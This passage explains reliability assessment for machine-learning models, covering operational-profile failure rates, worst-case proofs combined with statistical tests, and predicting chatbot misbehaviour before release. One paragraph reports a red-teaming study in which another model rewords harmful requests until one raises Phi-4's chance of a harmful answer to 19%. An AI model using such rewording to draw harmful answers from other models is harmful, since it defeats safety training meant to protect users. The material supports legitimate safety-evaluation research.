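Reliability assessment estimates how often a model will fail in service, given the operational profile (how likely each input is in use). Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells, estimate how robust the classifier is in each, and combine the results according to the profile:

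failure rate = the sum over all cells of (probability of the cell) × (share of the cell that fails)

The result is a probability of misclassification per input, with a confidence level.

As an invented example, suppose a road-sign camera misreads 0.01% of signs in dry weather, 0.5% in rain and 20% in snow, and that it spends 90% of its time in dry weather, 9% in rain and 1% in snow. The overall error rate is 0.25%, and most of the errors occur in snow. If snow rises to 5% of the time and dry weather falls to 86%, the overall rate quadruples to about 1.05%, although the classifier is the same.

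Two of the four researchers who proposed MLS², Xiaowei Huang and Xingyu Zhao, also helped develop this method. Their interest in both follows from the properties listed in MLS², because no single worst input determines how often a model is wrong in use. A worst-case proof can also reduce the number of statistical tests needed. Suppose an optimiser proves that the cells with 95% of the expected use contain no failures. To show that the model fails on less than 0.1% of all inputs, a tester need only show that it fails on less than 2% of the remaining ones, which takes 149 tests without a failure in the remaining cells instead of 2,995 overall. The saving depends on the 95% being right, so errors in the profile carry over to the conclusion.

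For chatbots, past conversations can provide the profile. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a test where a new model rewrites the last answer in conversations users had with an earlier model. Using about 1.3 million conversations, OpenAI predicted the rates of 20 kinds of unwanted behaviour and compared them with the rates after release. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst by roughly ten. The method cannot be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Here too, accuracy depended on the choice of conversations. Predictions from recent company traffic were off by an average factor of 1.75, and those from a public collection by 2.44.

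### What each side holds against the other

A low failure rate under random noise is little evidence of robustness to an attacker, who does not draw inputs at random. Szegedy and colleagues used optimisation to find adversarial examples in places where random noise hardly ever caused an error. Webb and colleagues concede that their method may be the wrong choice against a capable adversary, because failures may be rarer than the method's limit or have a probability of exactly zero under the chosen distribution.

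An attacker does not need to be sophisticated. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each harmful request 25 times, without trying to get around the safety training. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the most effective wording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from about one in a million to 19%. A user who tries several wordings and keeps the one that works is sampling from a different distribution than the tester did. Even without such users, a service that answers a million requests a day with a failure rate of one in a million will fail once a day on average.

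One argument against worst-case proofs is that a verifier gives the same negative verdict for a network that fails on one input in a billion as for one that fails on one in ten. Webb and colleagues argue that no classifier for a self-driving car will be free of failures, so its manufacturer needs to know whether the failure rate is acceptable. Jones and colleagues add that an optimiser may find failures too rare ever to occur in use, and may miss real ones by searching the wrong set of inputs or by stopping at a local optimum. Global optimisation solves only the problem of local optima.

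A robustness certificate also covers only a small region around one image, so conclusions about images in general still require statistics. Durand and colleagues, for example, proved 61 of 100 digit images robust to a camera roll of 5°. Each proof is certain, but if the 100 images were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such images that the verifier could prove robust runs from about 51% to 71%.
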